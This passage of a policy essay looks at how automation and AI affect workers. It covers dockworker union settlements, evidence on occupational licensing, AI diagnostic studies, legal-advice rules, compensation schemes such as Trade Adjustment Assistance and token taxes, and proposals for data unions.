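The main reply to the pessimistic view is that a group can keep campaigning after it settles. Spencer (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce, who opposes the idea, reports that Harold Daggett, president of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), called in November 2025 for dockworkers to strike companies that automate ports anywhere in the world. Daggett's union already had a six-year contract by then. The ILA's *Longshoremen Newsletter* (2026) goes beyond lost wages and argues that automation hollows out communities and threatens future generations. In August 2026, Daggett was still warning members not to relax, according to the ILA's *With Labor Day Fast Approaching in September* (2026). But he also told them to move more containers per hour so that employers would have less reason to automate, which helps dockworkers keep their jobs and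 does nothing for workers elsewhere.

A settlement can also fund the organization that keeps campaigning. Shipping companies have paid the East Coast union's members a royalty on containers since 1960, to make up for the work that containers eliminated. The new contract restored the full payment, after years in which employers kept half the money above a certain tonnage. Labor Notes reports that the union takes 10% of these royalties in dues, compared with 0.9% of ordinary pay. This income can fund long campaigns and lawsuits, but the union has no obligation to spend it on anyone but dockworkers.

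The West Coast union's history partly supports this reply. The union survived the 1960 bargain and was strong enough eleven years later to close the coast's ports and win back a pay guarantee. But it also kept making deals over technology. The Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck* reported that some people compared the union's 2002 contract to the 1960 agreement. In 2008, the union accepted automation in exchange for maintenance work.

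Those deals later made it harder to object. In 2019 a local branch of the union appealed against a permit for a terminal at the Port of Los Angeles. In a letter to the port, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) replied that the union's own contracts had already allowed employers to automate. Residents who had never signed those contracts also opposed the terminal, and the union was their strongest ally.

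## The view that protecting occupations costs the public more than it gives

A group that refuses to settle can still leave the public worse off if it wins a rule that raises the price of its services. Many economists make this complaint about occupational licensing, a legal requirement to hold a state-approved credential before doing certain work. AI increases the potential harm, because a rule that reserves work for licensed people also excludes machines, including any that do the work better or could serve people who can't afford a professional.

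### How licensing affects pay, jobs and quality

The share of American workers who need a license has grown from 5% in the 1950s to at least 20%, according to the Pioneer Institute, a Massachusetts think tank. Truck drivers must pass a medical exam and two tests, while electricians need years of classes and apprenticeship. These requirements keep out people who can't spare the time or money, so license holders have fewer competitors and can charge more.

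Unions can also restrict the supply of workers, so Sherk (2009) calls them "labor cartels" in *What Unions Do*, a Heritage Foundation report. But he grants that a union has little power over prices once customers can buy elsewhere. Licensing is harder to get around, because nobody in the state may legally sell the service without a license.

States disagree about which jobs need a license. *The (negative) value of a job license* (Clement, 2020) reports that half of them license carpenters, 43 license people who fish for a living, and only two license loggers. Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, used these differences to estimate the costs and benefits of licensing. They used national survey data to find occupations in which an unusually large share of workers held licenses, compared both with the same occupation in other states and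 with other occupations in the same state. They then checked whether pay and employment were unusual there too. Comparing whole occupations instead of individual workers avoids mistaking the abilities of people who get licenses for an effect of the license.

Going from no licensing to full licensing raised hourly wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cut employment by 29%. In a trade with 1,000 workers earning $20 an hour, that would leave about 710 workers earning $23 an hour. Employment of people aged 25 or younger fell by 48%.

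Kleiner and Soltas then used a model of the labor market to work out who gained and lost. If higher pay made up for the cost of training, people would keep entering the trade, so the fall in employment means workers lose overall. They used total spending on the service to judge whether customers gained or lost, because customers who thought the better quality was worth the higher price wouldn't take their money elsewhere.

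On this reasoning, licensing destroys about 12% of an occupation's surplus, the value that workers and customers together get from the trade beyond what it costs them. Workers bear about 70% of the loss. Their higher wages make up for only 60% of the cost of the required training. Customers value the training, but the extra amount they are willing to pay for it offsets only about 80% of the price increase. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, quotes an earlier summary by Kleiner that found "little improvement to service quality, health, and safety" from licensing.

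The evidence that workers lose is stronger than the evidence that customers do. The estimated loss to customers is small enough to be due to chance. The total loss ranges from about 8% to 22%, depending on how easily the model assumes workers and customers switch. When Kleiner and Soltas compared only similar occupations within a state, the estimated fall in employment shrank to about 8% and was no longer statistically significant.

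Kleiner and Soltas point out that new licensing laws may exempt people already in the trade, so the burden falls on those who enter later. The 1960 dock agreement divided gains and losses in much the same way. This division may help explain why trades campaign for rules that make workers worse off.

This evidence doesn't settle the question for medicine or law. Every state licenses doctors and lawyers, so there are no states without licensing to compare, and Kleiner and Soltas call their main findings "uninformative" about both. When they extrapolate to occupations that every state licenses, they find that licensing raises what customers are willing to pay by 50%, enough to make people better off overall. But evidence from trades like dispensing eyeglasses is a weak basis for that estimate. The estimate also compares licensed people with unlicensed people, whereas the alternative to a doctor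 may soon be a machine, and a license adds less if the machine is good.

### Machines that diagnose

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study, published in *Science* on October 22, that is the strongest evidence so far that AI is a good alternative to protected human work. The company's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates AI models as if they were a panel of doctors. It starts with a short description of a patient, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as it gets more information.

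Microsoft's AI diagnostic system found the right diagnosis 83% of the time on 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. General physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

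The typical cases matter more for licensing because they are closer to what most patients bring to a doctor. Out of 100 such cases, the physicians would have got 53 wrong and the machine 20. If hospitals saw a similar difference, a rule keeping the machine out would do far more harm through errors than through higher prices.

But simulated cases can't show whether they would. Every question in the simulation got a clear answer, but real patients forget symptoms or are too embarrassed to mention them. Medical journals also choose cases with something interesting to find, so these cases show little about how often the system would alarm a healthy person. The physicians worked alone, although specialist teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. A correct diagnosis helps only if the right treatment follows, which the study didn't test. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at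 a Boston hospital but has given no start date.

Other research points in a similar direction, with some reservations. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes a separate study in which o1, an older OpenAI model, beat physicians on tasks that included real emergency cases. The article still advises doctors to treat such models as a second opinion until trials follow patients forward in time. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that models often get the final diagnosis right but are worse at listing the other possible diagnoses, which doctors need early on to rule out dangerous ones.

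Together, the results undermine the claim that only a licensed doctor can diagnose well. They don't show that a machine can do all the other work a medical license covers, such as examining a patient or performing an operation. An economist could therefore favor keeping medical licenses while opening particular tasks to AI as the evidence comes in. California's new law on clinical decisions doesn't allow this, however accurate the AI is.

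### Legal advice and the people who go without it

Every US state bars nonlawyers from practicing law. Definitions vary, but in general anyone may publish legal information or sell blank forms, while only a lawyer may advise a particular person, draft documents for them or speak for them in court. A website can therefore explain what an eviction notice is, but may break the rules by telling a tenant which defense to use. A chatbot can move from general information to personal advice within a single conversation.

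In 1999 a federal judge applied these rules to software, banning the sale in Texas of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that prepared wills and other documents from a user's answers. Within months the state legislature legalized such programs, provided they carry a clear notice that they don't replace a lawyer's advice.

People who want to give free advice have had a harder time. The nonprofit Upsolve planned to train nonlawyer volunteers to help New Yorkers respond to debt collection lawsuits. A federal judge issued an order protecting the program in 2022, but an appeals court set it aside in 2025 and told the judge to apply a test more favorable to the state.

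Most of the people Upsolve wanted to help would not otherwise have had a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid across the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help, or too little, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. For people facing eviction alone, the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. A rule that protects them from bad advice but leaves them with none serves them poorly, unless the advice is bad enough to make things worse.

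A chatbot can invent a precedent or get a filing deadline wrong, and a tenant who relies on it can lose the case. A lawyer who made the same mistake could face a malpractice suit or professional discipline. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* observes that no comparable duties cover advice from AI, and suggests starting from the rules that already bind professionals. Making the company behind a chatbot responsible for its legal advice would address the danger more directly than banning the advice, and would allow the tenant to sue the company.

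*Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (Remus and Levy, 2017) reports that some law professors have predicted that machines will end lawyers' monopoly. Better machines can't end it on their own while the law still allows only lawyers to give individual advice.

### Telling public safety from self-interest

The dangers that professions warn about are usually real. Bad diagnoses and bad legal advice hurt people, and professionals see the results. But they see only some of the harm. A patient injured by a machine's mistake can describe what happened, while someone who never got an appointment may not know that an earlier diagnosis would have helped. Honest doctors can therefore exaggerate the risk of a competitor without noticing. Since members of a profession often sit on the board that writes its rules, their view can become law.

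The North Carolina dental board is a well-documented example. Most of its members were practicing dentists, and from 2006 it ordered salons and mall kiosks to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the US Supreme Court noted that few of the complaints to the board had mentioned harm to customers, and that most were about the low prices. The court ruled that a board run by people in the trade isn't immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

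Dentists worried about prices could still have been right about safety, so motive alone doesn't show that a rule is bad. A better test is whether anyone measured the harm the rule is supposed to prevent and compared it with the harm of going without the service. An expiry date is another good sign. AI changes so quickly that evidence from 2024 may be wrong about the systems of 2027, and if a rule lapses, its supporters must produce new evidence to renew it. A safety rule should also let a safer machine qualify. If no level of accuracy would be enough, the rule protects something other than safety, which could be a job or a principle worth defending.

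The restrictions on legal advice do badly by these standards. They usually have no end date, they apply even when the advice is correct, and most states offer software no way to qualify. Utah's trial of AI prescribing does better because doctors' supervision decreases in stages.

A profession can still get around these tests. Its members may write the exam that the machine has to pass, or get a temporary rule renewed every few years without much scrutiny. The Mackinac Center wants states to weigh costs against benefits for existing licenses as well as proposed ones. The Pioneer Institute reports that license holders oppose reform, and that legislators do too because they value the income from license fees.

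### Pasquale's defense of the professions

The law professor Frank Pasquale makes the strongest case for the professions, but he concedes a good deal to their critics. In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book, he proposes that AI should complement professionals, not replace them. But he welcomes robots that cut meat or do other dangerous work, as long as the people who did it are treated fairly, and he leaves open which barriers to automation make sense. In the interview *Automation of Labor, Labor of Automation*, he and Vaheesan discuss the complaint that professions are guilds that shut out competitors. Pasquale agrees that a teacher who only wants to keep earning a salary has no good argument against educational AI.

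Pasquale's main argument is about who holds authority. If software replaced teachers, the company that controlled it could decide how thousands of schools teach and grade. While teachers remain, thousands of people who know their students can each correct an unfair grade. He calls this "distributed, in-person, democratized expertise". He similarly fears that in health care, a few technology companies could buy up hospitals and rank doctors from head office. He would instead give doctors and nurses more control. He would also help cleaners, farmworkers and warehouse staff win some of the same standing, which partly answers the charge that he is defending people who are already privileged.

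Professionals also have to answer for their decisions. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, argues that people need reasons in ordinary language from a person responsible for the decision. Without them, an unfair decision may go unchallenged or even unnoticed. Pasquale (2019), in *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, adds that good professionals weigh facts against values and the needs of a particular case, which a measure of correct answers leaves out. The legal scholar Delacroix similarly argues that fully automating legal services would not automatically be legitimate, even if it made them better and easier to get, and that designers should start by building tools that help lawyers meet their responsibilities.

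Part of Pasquale's case is now out of date. In Robohub's *Automation should complement professional expertise, not replace it* (2016), he asked why anyone would presume that diagnostic robots were imminent, and ten years later AI was beating general physicians on simulated cases. But his argument about authority doesn't require machines to be worse than people. If anything, it matters more when the machines are good, because more people will then depend on whoever runs them.

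The economists' figures leave out effects on people who aren't customers. Kleiner and Soltas measure the benefit of licensing by what customers will pay, and state that they assume away effects on anyone else, giving the example of a passerby injured by a careless building worker. A profession's independence could also benefit people who aren't its customers. In 2015 Mona Hanna-Attisha, a pediatrician in Flint, Michigan, used hospital records to show that lead in children's blood had risen after the city changed its water supply. State officials had been insisting the water was safe. Most of the people she helped had never paid her, so her fees could not have reflected the value of her independence to them.

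### What the two sides dispute

In the trades that Kleiner and Soltas studied, benefits to outsiders would have to be worth more than 12% of the surplus for licensing to be a net benefit. Benefits that large seem implausible for opticians but less so for doctors. The economists' best evidence and Pasquale's best examples therefore mostly concern different occupations, and a person could support abolishing many licenses but keeping the medical one without contradiction.

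The real disagreement is about professions like medicine and law. Part of it is whether spreading authority among many professionals is a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. Pasquale's side has the stronger argument here. A hundred doctors with their own licenses, like officials who can refuse an order, are harder to control than one AI system used in a hundred clinics. Competing AI systems might also spread authority if patients could check a hospital's system against their own, but only a few companies build the leading models.

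It is much less clear whether professions use their authority for the public. Cases like the dental board's may be as common as cases like Hanna-Attisha's. In the late 1940s, the American Medical Association ran an expensive campaign against President Truman's plan for national health insurance, which would have helped many people who couldn't afford its members' fees. Neither Kleiner and Soltas's estimates nor Pasquale's examples show how often professionals use their independence on behalf of people who aren't paying them. Many professionals also have less independence than they used to. Most American doctors now work for hospitals or other companies, and a license doesn't stop an employer from retaliating against a doctor who objects.

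A license combines an exclusive right to do certain tasks with the standing to object when something is wrong. The economists criticize the exclusive right, while Pasquale's best arguments support the standing to object, and a state could try to separate the two. In his 2016 article, Pasquale wanted doctors to be able to inspect the data behind medical software, limit where hospitals use it and demand fair results. Doctors could have those powers over a system that was allowed to make routine diagnoses by itself, and patients would pay less. But if a hospital needs ten doctors to oversee its software where it once needed a hundred to see patients, only ten can object, and the hospital can replace any of them more easily.

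## The view that losers should be paid, and the reply that money does not restore influence

If hospitals let software make routine diagnoses, patients will pay less and some doctors will lose work. A government could tax part of the savings and give the money to those doctors, which might leave both patients and doctors better off than a rule that kept the software out. Economists have long made the same argument about trade. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor wrote that a state could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs and compensate those who lost income (Leibenluft, 2026, *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*).

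### Why pay people instead of protecting their jobs

Compensation lets a useful change go ahead, and the change may even raise wages. The average wage equals output per hour multiplied by the share of output that goes to workers, as Autor and Kausik (2026) note in *Resolving the automation paradox*. Suppose workers produce $100 an hour and receive 60% of it. If automation raises output to $110 and cuts their share to 58%, the average wage rises from $60 to $63.80. Autor and Kausik estimate that labor's falling share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and that a further fall would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied.

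These estimates assume competitive markets, and the US data end before generative AI arrived. An average can also rise while pay collapses in some trades. Supporters of compensation can accept that, because they want to pay the people in those trades.

Money can also reach people whom no union or association represents. A graduate no firm has hired has no employer to strike against, but she could receive a monthly check. People can also keep receiving payments after they leave a job, whereas a rule like the one that kept eight-man crews on the West Coast docks keeps people in jobs that no longer need doing.

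### Four kinds of payment

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. The American version covered workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs because of trade, and paid up to half the difference in wages for up to two years. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $40,000 one could get $5,000 a year. This encourages people to go back to work, so it helps only if there are jobs available.

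A basic income goes to every adult, whether or not they work, so nobody has to prove what caused their loss. But paying $12,000 a year to 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion annually, before any savings on other benefits.

Taxes on wages could not support that for long if AI replaced most work. *Position*, the 2026 paper on token taxes, borrows a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing labor, as a share of GDP:

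(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxation. If ε is 0.5, a fall in labor's share from 60% to 20% cuts the maximum from 46% of GDP to 18%.

A token tax would collect money from the use of AI instead. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies often charge by the token. Under the proposal, a 10% tax on a dollar's worth of tokens would send ten cents to the government of the country where the customer uses them. Greece or Argentina could therefore collect the tax without a leading AI company of its own. Since companies could understate their token counts, the cloud provider that runs the model would check them.

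At today's scale, such a tax would raise far too little to fund a basic income. At a rate of 10%, raising $3.1 trillion would require $31 trillion in taxed sales, roughly what the whole US economy produces in a year. The proposal also exempts sales from one business to another, so a bank that replaced its call center with a purchased chatbot would probably pay no tax. *Position* also acknowledges that firms could avoid the tax by running open models on their own computers, and that the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services.

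A public fund owns shares or other assets and uses the returns to pay residents or finance public services. If it owned part of the AI companies, its income could grow as those companies took over more work. But someone has to give the fund those shares or the money to buy them, and companies would resist more as the shares became more valuable.

| Payment | Who pays | Who receives | Who can end it |
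|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Taxpayers | Workers who lose a job and take a lower-paid one | The legislature, including by not renewing it |
| Basic income | Taxpayers | Every adult | The legislature |
| Shares in a public fund | Whoever supplies the assets, such as oil producers or AI companies | Residents, or the government on their behalf | Usually the legislature, unless a constitution protects the payments |
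| Token tax | AI companies, which may pass the cost to users | The government where people use the AI, which decides how to spend it | The legislature, possibly under foreign pressure |

In all four cases, the recipients have no way to keep the money coming except through politics or the courts.

### Sixty years of Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States has already tried paying people who lose out to economic change. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which began in 1962, offered income support and retraining to workers who lost jobs to imports. In exchange, unions would accept lower tariffs. The president of the steelworkers' union had proposed something similar in 1954, and John F. Kennedy's support for the idea helped him win organized labor's endorsement for president.

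For more than six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. Then the Reagan administration became stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to under 15% in each of the next two years.

The program also missed most of the people hurt by competition from China. Economists estimate that this competition eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 of them started training each year. Workers had to show that trade had caused their job loss. A similar test for AI would exclude most people whom firms never hired because of AI. Leibenluft therefore favors more generous help for everyone who loses a job, with extra support for people whom a new technology hurts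 in unusual ways.

Workers who did get help fared better than TAA's reputation suggests. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. After four years, participants had almost caught up with similar unemployed people who hadn't joined, but they had not made up the earnings they lost while training. The study may have stopped too early, and it covered the Great Recession, when even well-trained people struggled to find work.

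Hyman (2022), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used the fact that some government investigators approved far more petitions than others did in the same industry, so whether workers got help was partly luck. Using records on 300,000 workers, he found that those who won approval earned $50,000 more over ten years. This is probably the better estimate, because it largely avoids the problem that people who choose to retrain may differ from those who don't. The gains faded with time, though mainly in states where training was short.

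The wage insurance described above also did well. *Wage Insurance* (2024), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, compares workers who lost their jobs just before and just after the qualifying age of 50. Eligibility raised workers' chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years and their total earnings over four years by more than $18,000. Higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits covered the program's whole cost. A much larger program might do worse, because employers who knew the government would top up wages could offer less.

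TAA also had political effects. Kim and Pelc (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, compared US counties with similar exposure to imports and found fewer demands for trade protection where workers had a history of successful TAA petitions. The same was true within the steel industry, which asks for protection unusually often. Yotam Margalit found that trade-related job losses reduced President George W. Bush's vote in 2004 more in places where officials had turned down more applicants. Ritchie and You (2021), in *Trump and trade*, link TAA benefits to modestly lower support for Donald Trump in 2016. County comparisons can't rule out other differences between places, but in all three studies the backlash was weaker where workers got more help.

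Supporters of free trade wanted compensation to weaken opposition to it. Richardson, in *Trade Adjustment Assistance under the United States Trade Act of 1974*, says one of the program's goals was to "bleed political pressure for protectionism". Unions came to call the program "burial insurance" because it paid workers after their jobs were gone and did nothing to save those jobs. If payments to people who lose work to AI had the same effect, those people would put less pressure on governments to limit AI. People who think the change is worth having would welcome that, but the wider public would lose an ally, as it does when a union accepts a buyout.

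Congress usually created or extended Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) when it was also voting on trade, as in 1962, 1974, 2002 and 2015. The large 2009 expansion was an exception, passed as part of a recession stimulus. In 2022 no major trade agreement needed votes, and Congress let the program lapse. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that existing recipients can keep their benefits but new groups of workers can't join. By December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were waiting for investigations that the law no longer allowed, according to the updated fact sheet *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2022). The U.S. Department of Labor shut down the online petition system in May 2025.

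### Recipients with nothing to withhold

TAA's lapse supports the main objection to compensation, that people who live on a payment depend on the payer's goodwill. If the state cuts the payment, they cannot strike because they have no jobs, and if AI has also reduced the value of everyone else's work, nobody can strike on their behalf.

The same problem occurs on a smaller scale in families. A spouse without their own income may be supported generously for decades, but has little protection if that support ends. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, cites evidence that having their own income helps women leave unhappy marriages without making satisfied women more likely to divorce. When couples divorce after the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by 45% on average, compared with 21% for men, partly because many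 women gave up paid work to raise children.

Retired people are a good counterexample. They have no work to withdraw, yet American politicians rarely dare to cut Social Security. When President George W. Bush proposed moving part of it into private accounts in 2005, Congress never voted on the plan. Retirees vote in large numbers and have a powerful organization, AARP. Younger workers also expect to claim benefits, so they have a reason to defend the program.

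A basic income could gain the same kind of support. If a government cut everyone's monthly check by $100, every recipient would notice, and opposition parties would have an obvious issue to campaign on. So a universal payment can make a loss that few people would otherwise notice visible to everyone. But that helps people defend only the payment. They would have no similar reason to notice if officials stopped listening to them about policing or schools. And if elections came to have less effect on governments, the payment would be less safe.

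### States that live on oil

Political scientists have looked for this kind of dependence in states that get much of their income from oil. In 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested several reasons. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less cause to demand a say. It can also afford more police and soldiers. Oil wealth may also bring fewer of the social changes, such as more education and skilled work, that usually help people organize.

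Comparing countries with one another can't settle whether oil makes them less democratic. A country may depend on oil because a bad government ruined its other industries, and some oil states were monarchies before anyone found oil there. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, some back to the nineteenth century, and found no general tendency for growing oil income to make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil that foreign companies had owned and so kept far more of the money. Their explanation fits well with the dependence argument, which is about who receives the income. But much else changed in the 1970s, so the dispute remains open.

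*Position* claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens have mostly lived well. The mistake matters because the Gulf, where citizens had high incomes but no reliable way to defend them, is the better warning for rich countries. In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries have been happier than private ones. After oil prices crashed in 2014, Gulf governments cut subsidies on necessities, and when people objected, the authorities often responded with more repression.

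Norway is a harder case for the dependence argument. Its government invests oil income in a fund worth far more than the country's annual GDP, and parliament decides how much to spend each year. Autor and Kausik cite it as an exception to the poor democratic record of mineral-rich states. But most Norwegian adults work, and taxes on ordinary earnings and spending still pay for most of what the government does. The government thus needs its people much as other rich democracies do, and it has never managed its oil income while governing people whose work it didn't need.

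Alaska comes closer to a basic income because it pays most residents an equal yearly dividend from its oil fund. Residents have defended the money. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a proposal to use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. But in 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which left each recipient with $1,022. The state supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the constitution protects the fund's savings but not the yearly payment. Mike Dunleavy won the next governor's race after promising full dividends, but legislators kept paying less than the old formula required.

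So even voters who care a great deal about a payment may not be able to protect it. Alaskans kept most of their political influence, but they also have jobs, can move to another state, and have rights under federal law. People who had lost most of their economic value to AI might have only the legal rights.

### What people value in work

Some losses from unemployment are not financial. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. He classified most of the workers by what they valued most about having a job. About 26% mainly valued pay and benefits, 33% purpose, learning or contributing to society, 23% the company of others, and 17% status. The proportions were similar for rich and poor, and for office and manual workers.

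The survey also asked what guaranteed income people would accept to leave their job. About three-quarters said they would quit for their full current pay or less, while 20% would refuse even 120% of it. So most people think money could make up for losing their work. But they might not actually quit. Chan and colleagues report that 85% to 89% of lottery winners in American and Swedish studies kept working, although many of the prizes were too small to replace a lifetime's pay. The survey's Indian respondents were also unusually educated and urban.

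A survey question about quitting also gives people a choice that a layoff doesn't. Chan and colleagues find that people who choose to retire usually remain satisfied with their lives, while those forced out by an employer or illness do much worse. In Denmark, which has a generous welfare state, people who lost their jobs when plants closed were 79% more likely to die that year and still 11% more likely twenty years later.

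Jacobs expresses the payment a worker would need to leave voluntarily as

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

where M is her pay, N_W is the value she gets from the job apart from money, N_NW is what she would get from life outside it, and α is the value to her of an extra dollar. A teacher who earns $50,000 and would need another $8,000 a year to make up for missing her pupils and colleagues would accept $58,000.

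That sum would compensate the teacher but not cover everyone else's loss. While she had the job, she could refuse to teach something false, and her pupils' parents benefited from that whether or not they knew it. She has no reason to charge for their benefit when she leaves. Jacobs asked about purpose, belonging and status, but not about whether people valued the power to refuse or to strike. His results can't show what people would want in return for giving up that power, but they suggest that many would accept little. Workers who thought AI was likely to take their job asked for less money to leave, although the survey can't show which came first.

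### What parties propose

Parliaments have hardly discussed paying people who lose work to AI. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg searched 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find the 5,317 speeches about AI and work and classify the responses speakers proposed, and they checked a sample by hand. Investment and adoption made up 55.2% of the responses, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation only 2.3%.

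The few speakers who proposed compensation mostly wanted ordinary income support or shorter working hours. Taxes on robots were counted as regulation, so the figure slightly understates interest in taxing AI to pay for the losses it causes. The low share may also reflect timing. Few people could yet prove they had lost a job to AI, and politicians tend to discuss payments once there are many people to pay. A parliament can also pass a payment after very little debate, so few speeches about compensation need not mean that it is unlikely to become law.

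Regulation was more popular, but much of it was about particular groups. The largest part, 36%, covered copyright and protection for the creative trades and the media. Workplace surveillance, platform work and human oversight of decisions together made up 13%, or about 3% of all the proposed responses. So politicians showed almost as little interest in giving workers a say over AI at work as in paying them. They gave much more attention to illustrators, musicians and newspapers, whose losses are concentrated and easy to blame on AI.

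### Payments that carry control

A payment can restore some influence if it comes with a vote over the assets behind it. Company shares are the obvious way to do this, because shareholders elect the directors. If a public fund held voting shares in an AI company and its members elected the fund's managers, the members could, through those managers, vote against a director or oppose a merger. They would also have a legal claim to property, which is usually harder for a legislature to take away than a yearly payment.

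How much influence they gained would depend on the voting rights attached to their shares. Founders of technology companies often keep shares with extra votes. If the founders own 15% of a company's shares and have ten votes per share, while everyone else has one, a fund with 10% of the shares gets about 4% of the votes. Shares with no votes would pay the fund the same dividend but give it no say in the company's decisions.

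Most public funds give residents little direct control. Alaska's governor appoints the state fund's trustees, and residents receive dividends but don't vote on how it invests. Norway's fund makes no direct payments to residents, but it holds shares in thousands of companies and votes at their meetings under rules that the elected parliament oversees. Norwegians therefore have some indirect influence over those companies, as long as they can still influence parliament by voting.

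Giving voting shares to individuals has a different weakness, because people can sell them. Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s. Many people needed cash and sold theirs for very little, and managers and a few wealthy investors ended up controlling much of Russian industry. A person who has just lost a job to AI would be under similar pressure to sell. A fund that members govern together avoids that problem if individual members can't sell their shares, but the members must be able to remove the fund's managers.

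Sweden came close to creating large funds of this kind. In 1976 its main union federation adopted a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner that would have required larger companies to issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits every year to funds controlled by workers' representatives. In time the funds could have owned a majority of many companies. Business groups fought the plan for years, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm in October 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version that December, and a new government abolished the funds after the 1991 election. Swedish employers had lived with high taxes and generous benefits for decades, so they evidently found the loss of control hardest to accept. Even Meidner's original plan would have given votes only to unions and employees, not to pensioners or customers.

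## The view that people who supply training data should organize as workers

People who live on a payment instead of wages can't strike, but they may still have data that AI companies want. AI models learn from text, pictures, clicks and recordings that billions of people have supplied, mostly without pay and often without knowing it. Supporters of "data as labor" want to treat those people as workers who can bargain collectively over terms and pay. If they succeeded, a very diffuse group would become organized.

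### Why call it labor?

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues made the economic case. Someone who reviews a barbershop or tags a friend in a photo creates data that is useful to a technology company and gets a free service in return. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues think this exchange gives people too little reason to supply good data and leaves the companies with too much of the gain.

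Their co-authors included the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl. In *Should we treat data as labor?*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, Lanier and Weyl blame the small number of buyers. A company that faces little competition for data can keep the price low, much as a monopoly seller keeps its price high. They think more competition might help but doubt it would be enough, because large platforms have a big advantage over small ones. They also propose "data labor unions" that would negotiate payments, call strikes and certify the quality of members' data. Governments would give users ownership of their data and might set a minimum data wage.

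Labor law helps employees bargain because a worker usually needs the job more than the employer needs that worker. People who supply data to a large platform are in a similar position. Calling them workers sounds odd, since few people feel they are working when they skip a song, but the label could also matter in court. In the United States, employees can form a union and strike for higher pay, while independent sellers who agree on a price usually break antitrust law. To operate, a data union might need an exemption like the one employees have.

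### How a data union would work

Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* describes an imagined future in which people join "data coalitions", some with many millions of members. By law, members control their coalition through direct or delegated votes, and anyone who dislikes its decisions can leave for another. The coalition negotiates privacy policies and terms of service with technology companies. It can threaten to withhold members' data, but members can also lose access to some services if it does.

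Bargaining as a group makes sense even for people who only want money. Data about one person often reveals something about others, as a DNA test does about the customer's siblings. A company that has bought one sibling's results has less need for the other's, so each has a reason to sell first and ask for less. RadicalxChange's *Data Coalitions and Escrow Agents* calls this a race to the bottom.

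Dividing the money is harder. Suppose a model is worth $90 and needs data from any two of three people. If one person leaves, the model still works, so paying each person for what their data adds to the other two's would give all three nothing. Yet if any two leave, the company loses the whole $90.

The Shapley value, a fairer method from game theory, averages what a person adds to every possible group of the others. In this example it gives each person $30. But Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, note that applying it to real data would mean retraining the model on every possible subset, which is more than a billion models for only 30 contributors. A real coalition would probably have to use equal shares or rough categories instead.

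If AI companies paid $10 billion a year into a fund for 1 billion contributors, an equal share would be only $10. If half the money went to the most valuable 1% of contributors, those 10 million people would get $500 each and everyone else about $5. Lanier suggested in 2019 that a family of four might one day earn $20,000 a year from its data. Paying every American at that rate would cost about $1.7 trillion a year.

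### Why authors could organize

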